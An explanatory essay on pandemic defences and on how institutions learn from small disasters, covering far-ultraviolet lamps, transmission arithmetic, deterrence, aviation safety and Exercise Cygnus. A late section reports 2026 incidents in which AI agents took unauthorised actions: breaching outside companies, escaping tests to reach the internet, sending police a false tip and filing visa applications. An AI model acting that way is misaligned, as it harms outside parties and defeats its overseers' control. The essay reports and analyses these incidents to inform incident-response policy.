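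*Far-ultraviolet light* has a shorter wavelength than the light from the ultraviolet lamps hospitals have long used, and it seems to kill microbes without penetrating far enough into skin or eyes to injure people. In a room-sized test chamber in 2022, five far-ultraviolet lamps reduced airborne bacteria by 98 per cent while researchers kept releasing more. The lamps produce some ozone, so rooms still need ventilation, and evidence on long-term exposure is limited. There is also little evidence yet that they reduce infections among people. Results with older ultraviolet lamps have varied. In schools near Philadelphia in 1941, about 13 per cent of susceptible pupils caught measles where classrooms had lamps, compared with 54 per cent where they did not, but several later trials found little benefit. In a trial in four Australian care homes, published in 2025, infections were 9 per cent lower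 on the main measure, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

The prices below are approximate, and installation can cost more than the equipment.

| Measure | Strongest evidence | Rough unit cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reusable respirators | Laboratory tests of filters | $20 to $50, or over $1,000 if powered | On sale, but most countries would need far more |
| Ventilation and filtration | Comparisons of similar buildings | $100 to $500 for a portable filter | On sale, though refitting buildings takes years |
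| Far-ultraviolet lamps | Tests with airborne microbes in closed rooms | Hundreds to thousands of dollars | On sale, but unproven at reducing infections |
| Rapid vaccines | Large trials against Covid-19 | About $20 a dose in 2020 | Months after the alarm, if one works at all |

### How far transmission has to fall

An outbreak shrinks when each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. If each would normally infect three, transmission has to fall by more than 67 per cent. Suppose cleaner air cuts it by 45 per cent and respirators cut what remains by another 45 per cent. Each case then infects

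3 × 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.91

others, and the outbreak shrinks, though slowly. An outbreak of 10,000 current infections would cause about 98,000 more and take some sixteen months to die out, if each round of infection lasted five days. If each case infected only 0.5 others, the same outbreak would cause 10,000 more and end in about ten weeks. Getting just below one is enough in principle, but a margin saves a great many people.

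Multiplying the effects of the two measures is correct only if they work independently. Filters and ultraviolet lamps in the same room don't, because both clean the same air. If a filter alone lowers the amount of virus in a room by 45 per cent, it removes virus at about 0.82 times the rate at which the room was already losing it. An equally effective lamp adds another 0.82. With both running, the amount left is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.82 + 0.82), or 38 per cent, instead of the 30 per cent given by multiplying. If infections fall in proportion to the virus in the air, each case would then infect 1.14 others, and the outbreak would grow.

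The measures may also leave people unprotected at home. If 40 per cent of infections happen at home and nobody installs anything there, each case will infect 1.2 others at home even if every office and school is perfectly safe. To contain the outbreak, people would have to isolate from their families or install the equipment at home too.

Respirators work only if people wear them. If two-thirds of people comply, and the benefit falls in proportion, a 45 per cent reduction in transmission becomes 30 per cent. Even with cleaner air still providing its full 45 per cent reduction, each case would infect 1.16 others. Compliance may be lower. In a trial in 600 Bangladeshi villages during the Covid-19 pandemic, free masks and vigorous promotion raised the share of people wearing masks from 13 to 42 per cent, and confirmed infections with symptoms fell by about 9 per cent. People might well comply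 more during a plague that was killing a third of those infected, though some would stop going to work.

Containing a more contagious pathogen requires a much larger reduction in transmission. If each case infects six others, the original two measures reduce that number to 1.8, and a third independent measure of the same strength reduces it to 0.998. If each case infects fifteen, as with measles in a population without immunity, transmission has to fall by over 93 per cent. Buterin's guess of an eighteenfold reduction, mentioned earlier, would be enough even for that. It relies on a fourfold reduction from cleaner air, which is close to the Italian result, but he applies it to all transmission, not just that in ventilated classrooms. The evidence so far doesn't support a figure as high as his for a whole society.

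### Whether preparedness discourages attackers

Defences might also reduce the number of attacks. In August 2026, Harvard's Belfer Center published *Deterrence by Resilience*, a report on biological threats (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026). As its title suggests, it treats the ability to withstand an attack as a way to deter one. Buterin similarly argues that attackers may be put off if they are likely to fail. The report also covers prevention, detection, tracing attacks to their source, response and recovery, and warns that AI, cheaper DNA and automated laboratories are giving new actors capabilities that only state programmes used to have.

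How well deterrence works depends on what the attacker wants. Esvelt distinguishes powerful nations, rogue states, extremists who want to coerce somebody, and zealots who want mass death for its own sake. He thinks powerful nations and rogue states can be deterred, and extremists can be to some extent. Threats of punishment won't stop zealots, who will give up only if they believe every method available to them will fail.

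Suppose that ten groups would attempt an attack, six to coerce and four to kill, and that half of all attempts would start a pandemic, giving five pandemics. If defences cut the chance of success to one in ten, the expected number would fall to one. If they also discouraged half of the six groups that wanted to coerce, it would fall to 0.7. In this example, nearly all the benefit comes from making attacks fail, and deterrence adds a little. Preparedness is therefore worth paying for even if it deters nobody, and it would be a mistake to rely on deterrence where the defences themselves are weak.

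Deterrence also requires publicity. The United States has advertised its stockpile of smallpox vaccine, and Esvelt wants nations to announce other defences as soon as they exist. But Monrad and colleagues want attackers to remain unsure which DNA suppliers might let an order through. Both positions are sensible, because a government can safely publicise a strong defence, while publishing the details of a patchy one would show attackers which gaps to exploit. An attacker could also release a pathogen in a country with no defences and let it spread from there, and Esvelt doubts that adequate protection will reach everyone in the near or medium term.

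Punishing misuse requires finding out who was responsible. An open letter published by GEN calls for mandatory screening of nucleic acid synthesis orders and mandatory records of all orders. It argues that people are less likely to misuse DNA if they know investigators can trace them. That seems plausible for a researcher with a career to protect. But the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, an American advisory group, thinks investigators are still not fully ready to identify the next attacker, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*.

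### Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab

The AI Biosecurity Lab, which the British government announced on 24 October 2026, will be an independent non-profit that uses AI against biological threats. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million of its £300 million backing. OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. These contributions are mostly the companies' own services, which can't pay for equipment such as sewage samplers or for biologists' salaries.

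The laboratory will begin with earlier detection and faster development of vaccines and treatments. AI could plausibly help with both, by recognising unfamiliar sequences in wastewater or suggesting vaccine designs. But designing a vaccine already takes only about a day, so larger reductions in development time would have to come from faster testing and manufacture. The laboratory's initial priorities do not include respirators, ventilation or far-ultraviolet light, which would have to hold transmission down until a vaccine arrived.

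The government has promised details of the scientific advisory committee "in due course". It has not said over how many years the money will be spent, how much will go to each task, or what result would count as success. It also has not explained how a laboratory that gets so much of its backing from two AI companies will handle findings that embarrass them. These omissions are normal for a new body, but they leave little to judge beyond the size of the commitment.

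### What a demonstration would look like

Containment is possible if the outbreak is detected while there are still few enough infections to manage, and if measures already in place push transmission well below one new infection per case. Those measures have to work nearly everywhere that infected people travel, and essential workers have to keep working in the meantime. No country has shown that it can do all this against a new pathogen that spreads to three people per case. A government can't test the whole response by releasing such a pathogen, but it could test each part separately.

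Officials could test screening by placing realistic orders without warning and publishing how many suppliers caught them, but not which ones failed. They could test detection by adding a harmless genetic marker to the wastewater of a few aircraft and measuring how long laboratories took to notice it. They could also ask the staff of a power station to work in respirators for two weeks and count how many took them off.

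Researchers could test air cleaning against ordinary winter illness. They could choose twenty similar towns, fit filters and lamps in the schools, workplaces and homes of ten picked at random, and compare infections over several winters. Each person with seasonal flu typically infects about 1.3 others, so measures strong enough to contain a pathogen that spreads from each person to three others would bring flu down to about 0.4. Visitors would still bring flu in, but each outbreak would soon die out. If flu kept spreading within the ten towns, the measures would be cutting transmission by less than 23 per cent, whereas containing the more infectious pathogen would require a cut of about two-thirds.

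## Whether societies learn from small disasters in time

A government could find weaknesses without an outbreak by testing screening, detection and air cleaning separately. Governments seldom run such tests, so most learning has to come from things that go wrong. Some people trust ordinary institutions to adapt, and others hope society will gain from attacks. Both groups assume that people will learn enough from small disasters before a large one happens.

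### Commercial aviation

Airlines probably have the best record of any industry. Arnold Barnett of MIT has tracked the number of passenger boardings per passenger death on commercial flights worldwide. The table combines the figures MIT News reported for 1968 to 2017 with those it later reported for 2018 to 2022.

| Period | Boardings per death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
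| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

The risk of flying fell 39-fold in about half a century, roughly halving every decade. Better engines, navigation and flight simulators account for some of this, as does an unusual system for learning from failure.

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early while approaching Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and just missed the same ridge. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. In response, the American aviation regulator arranged in 1976 for NASA to collect confidential reports from pilots of every airline. NASA removes the names, and a pilot who promptly reports an unintended violation can usually avoid a penalty.

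Air accident investigators are separate from the regulator, so they can criticise it. Under international rules, the only purpose of their investigations is to prevent another accident, and American law keeps their conclusions out of lawsuits for damages. When they find a dangerous fault in an aircraft, the regulator can order every operator of that model to repair it.

Even this system can be too slow. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, American regulators told pilots how to handle the fault but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia less than five months later, killing 157.

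### When somebody causes the failure on purpose

Independent investigation and compulsory repairs would help against attackers as well as accidents. Confidential reporting helps less against attackers because they won't report themselves, though a guard who left a gate open might report the mistake. The greatest difference between attacks and accidents is that an attacker may change his method in response to these measures.

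After the hijackings of September 2001, regulators required cockpit doors that nobody in the cabin could force open. The two pilots mentioned earlier, who crashed their aircraft in Namibia in 2013 and the French Alps in 2015, used these doors to lock their colleagues out. Investigators announced the cause of the first crash within a month, but the European regulator recommended keeping two people in the cockpit at all times only after the second crash, which killed 150 people. The doors may still have prevented more deaths than they contributed to, since they made it much harder to repeat the 2001 hijackings.

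Small attacks don't always prompt a defence, even against the same method. In December 1994 a terrorist testing a liquid explosive killed one passenger on a Philippine airliner, and within weeks police in Manila uncovered his plan to destroy about a dozen aircraft. Governments didn't restrict liquids in cabin baggage until August 2006, after British police broke up a similar plot.

### Near misses that look like successes

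People often take a lucky escape as a sign that they were safe. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, asked students, NASA staff and contractors to judge a manager whose space mission had succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one. In a second set of experiments, participants who were told about earlier near misses felt safer and chose riskier options than those who weren't.

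Surviving a disaster can be a sound reason to feel a little safer. Suppose engineers think a bridge is equally likely to have a 10 per cent or a 50 per cent chance of collapsing in a flood, an average risk of 30 per cent. If it survives one flood, the chance that it is the stronger kind rises to 64 per cent, and the average risk falls to 24 per cent. But if divers then find that the flood washed away half a foundation, the next flood is more dangerous than the engineers had thought. Dillon and Tinsley considered whether their participants were revising the odds in this way, and concluded that people can feel less danger without lowering their estimate of the probability.

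The effect depends on how people interpret the event. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, used scenarios that included a hurricane and an oil rig in the path of a storm. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen took more risks afterwards, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. The choices were hypothetical, so the effect may be weaker among professionals with real responsibilities. Still, how officials describe a failed attack probably matters. For example, they could present the small number of known PHP2Shell victims as proof that slow updating is safe, or point out that more than half the exposed servers were still vulnerable a month later.

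### Complex systems and hidden errors

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that even careful study of past failures may not prevent the next one. In some systems, such as nuclear power stations, parts interact in ways that nobody can fully foresee, and one failure leads to another too quickly for anyone to intervene. Perrow thought serious accidents in such systems were inevitable, however rare, and that extra safety devices could make matters worse by adding parts. A system with 100 parts has 161,700 possible combinations of three failures. After an accident, engineers can guard against the combination that caused it and still know nothing about the others.

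In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested this argument on American nuclear weapons, whose guardians had strong reasons to be careful. He found a long series of near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard in Minnesota mistook a bear on a fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the sabotage alarm. A faulty alarm system at an airfield in Wisconsin responded by sending pilots to their nuclear-armed fighters, and an officer had to drive towards the runway to stop them.

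Sagan also found that people had strong reasons to hide or play down mistakes that could damage their careers, and that secrecy kept others from learning about them. More optimistic scholars, who had studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, credited constant training and backup systems with keeping dangerous organisations safe. There has been no accidental nuclear war, but that doesn't show whether skill or luck mattered more.

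Aviation is evidence against any general claim that complex systems can't learn. But airlines operate tens of millions of flights a year, which provide many small failures to study, and a crash is hard to hide. An agency that guards against one very rare attack has neither advantage.

### What remained after Covid-19

Covid-19 killed millions of people, and some of what governments built in response has lasted. Many places now monitor wastewater for viruses, and a World Bank fund set up in 2022 pays for preparedness in poorer countries. In 2024, governments amended the international health rules to add a higher level of alert for pandemics.

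Other capabilities lapsed as the emergency receded. Britain sold its new vaccine manufacturing centre in 2022, before it had opened, and in March 2023 paused the regular testing of randomly sampled households that it had used to estimate how many people were infected. The American government cancelled about $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines in August 2025, despite the technology's role in some of the fastest-developed Covid-19 vaccines. Spending that governments have to renew each year seems particularly easy to abandon.

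Countries in the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, but they can't sign or ratify it until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits of research on them (Africa Global Village, *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*, 2026). Poorer countries want assurance that they will get the vaccines that result from the samples and genetic sequences they share. According to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*, richer countries want users to have anonymous access to the sequences, which would make such a promise very hard to enforce. Anonymity could also make it harder to find out who had looked up a dangerous sequence.

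WHO's member states had still not finished the Pandemic Agreement's PABS annex in November 2026, when they reaffirmed their aim of completing it by May 2027, according to *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). If they succeed, they will have finished the text more than seven years after the pandemic was declared, and countries will still have to ratify it.

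### Rehearsing a disaster

An exercise can reveal weaknesses without hurting anyone. In October 2016, about 950 people from British government bodies and emergency services took part in Exercise Cygnus, which simulated a severe flu pandemic. They concluded that the country's plans and resources would not be enough. Another exercise that year, Alice, dealt with a coronavirus and raised questions about protective equipment, quarantine and contact tracing.

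By June 2020, months into COVID-19, officials had completed only eight of the 22 detailed recommendations from the Cygnus pandemic exercise. The government had reassigned some of the staff responsible to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal. The exercise did help ministers, who in 2020 adapted emergency legislation drafted after it, but drafting a law costs much less than expanding hospitals and care homes.

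The streaming company Netflix made its rehearsals harder to ignore. Around 2010 its engineers wrote Chaos Monkey, a program that switches off the company's own servers at random during working hours. An engineer whose software can't cope finds out at once and has to repair it. In September 2014, Amazon, which rents servers to Netflix, had to restart many of those servers for an urgent security repair. It restarted 218 of the more than 2,700 that ran one of Netflix's main databases. Of those 218, 22 failed to come back, but viewers lost no service.

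Random tests are less useful against deliberate attacks. Suppose a system of 100 servers fails only if two particular ones go down together. There are 4,950 possible pairs, so switching off one random pair every working day would take about nineteen years, on average, to find that pair. An attacker who had studied the system could choose it on the first day. Netflix had an outage on Christmas Eve 2012, when an accident at Amazon disabled equipment that directed traffic to Netflix's servers. Netflix later began to rehearse losing whole regions.

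### The response to the AI incidents of 2026

Incidents in 2026 give a more recent measure of how fast companies and governments respond. Between July and October, four AI companies disclosed about 30 cases in which AI agents took unauthorised actions during training or testing. About half affected an outside party, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by an executive of a security company. Organisations would need many of the same procedures to respond to a deliberate attack, although these cases were not misuse because nobody was using the agents to harm those outsiders.

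Some disclosures came much faster than others. The first row below takes the date of OpenAI's announcement from Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), and the other rows come from the TechRadar article.

| Incident | Delay |
|---|---|
| OpenAI agents breached Hugging Face in July | Three weeks at most until OpenAI disclosed it |
| An Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip | 72 days until Anthropic detected it |
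| OpenAI's breach in Australia | 84 days until OpenAI notified Australia |
| Google's Gemini breached three companies in May | About four months until Google confirmed it |

Organisations often keep security logs for only 90 days. One that learned of a breach 84 days after it happened would have less than a week to save the evidence, and one that learned after four months might have none left.

METR and Redwood Research, two outside evaluators, investigated OpenAI's internal systems and found new weaknesses. OpenAI said it had repaired the weaknesses that affected the safeguards it was using, but the evaluators had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Unlike official accident investigators, the evaluators have no legal power to enter a company or demand its records.

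OpenAI also paused one kind of training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). In September, another of its models nevertheless got limited access to the internet during research. OpenAI paused training again, this time for 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. Before resuming on 1 October, it blocked internet access, had teams of agents test the new barriers and fixed the flaws they found.

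The first round of repairs was therefore not enough. Anthropic had similar trouble in August, weeks after the Hugging Face breach became public, when one of its models submitted 19 visa applications to the American government. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and a British government laboratory disclosed several more incidents on a single day that month. OpenAI's review led it to notify more than 100 organisations. But the number of disclosures is a poor measure of whether such incidents were becoming more common, because companies that search their old records will find more incidents even if fewer are happening.

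The visa applications prompted the first action by the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, according to Gold (2026) in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. On 9 October the Force said that companies must disclose such incidents and remedy any harm. Aydogan (2026) notes in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* that it named no penalties or means of enforcement. A week later, three federal agencies published ten practices for preventing and handling incidents during training and testing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes these practices as voluntary.

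The AI incident-reporting practices described in Hoefer (2026), *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, borrow several good ideas from aviation. They cover near misses as well as incidents, and they call for developers to find the root cause and strengthen controls before restarting a system. But Hoefer warns that a candid report could help a plaintiff or prosecutor prove what a company knew and when. Companies therefore have a reason to write less candidly. Aviation reduced this problem by protecting its reports.

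Legislation has moved more slowly. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, two members of Congress introduced a bill that would require incident reports within 15 days and let the government order a shutdown. It was still in committee in late November. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others, so it might not have applied to the breach that prompted it. European law may have a similar gap. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that companies had to report the July incident under the EU's rules but may not have to report future ones.

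By 1 December, Democrats had won control of the next Congress and were planning to investigate how AI companies disclose incidents (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). More than four months after the first disclosure, the companies had changed their practices considerably, but the main federal proposals were still bills. Open-weight models had recently trailed closed ones by four to seven months on hacking tasks. With a lag that short, people outside the companies could have had models of similar ability before Congress acted.

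### When a small shock leads to lasting change

Safety changes tend to last longest when nobody has to keep choosing them. A reinforced cockpit door still works after the people who fitted it have retired, and an airline has to obey a safety order whether or not its managers remember the crash that prompted it. Precautions that people must renew are more likely to lapse. The economist Justin Gallagher found in 2014 that more Americans bought flood insurance after a flood in their area, but that the effect disappeared within about nine years.

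A lasting response can also increase the danger. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the United States greatly expanded its research on dangerous pathogens. This helped it prepare for another attack but also gave more people access to the pathogens. If the FBI was right that the sender worked in an army laboratory, he had the same kind of access.

People also have to understand what has happened. When Aum Shinrikyo released anthrax from a building in Tokyo in 1993, officials investigated complaints about the smell but did not recognise an attack, and scientists confirmed the anthrax only years later. The cult's sarin attack in Matsumoto in June 1994 killed several people, but the police focused for months on a local man who had reported the poisoning and whose wife was among the victims. They were not ready to raid the cult until nine months after the attack, and its members attacked the Tokyo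 underground first.

Suppose, with invented rates, that a small attack occurs once every five years on average and a large one once every fifty, independently of each other. If every small attack led at once to an adequate defence, there would be a 91 per cent chance of having the defence before the first large attack. If only one small attack in five led to a defence, the chance would fall to 67 per cent, and if that defence also took three years to build, to 63 per cent.

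Those figures apply only if small attacks happen. An attacker may have no reason to start small, and the first to use a new weapon may be skilled enough to succeed. Even if the power law fitted to past terrorist attacks still held, about one in 25 record-setting attacks would be at least ten times as deadly as the previous record. A contagious pathogen might give no useful warning, because a release that fails to spread may go unnoticed, while one that does spread may cross several borders before anyone knows it was deliberate.
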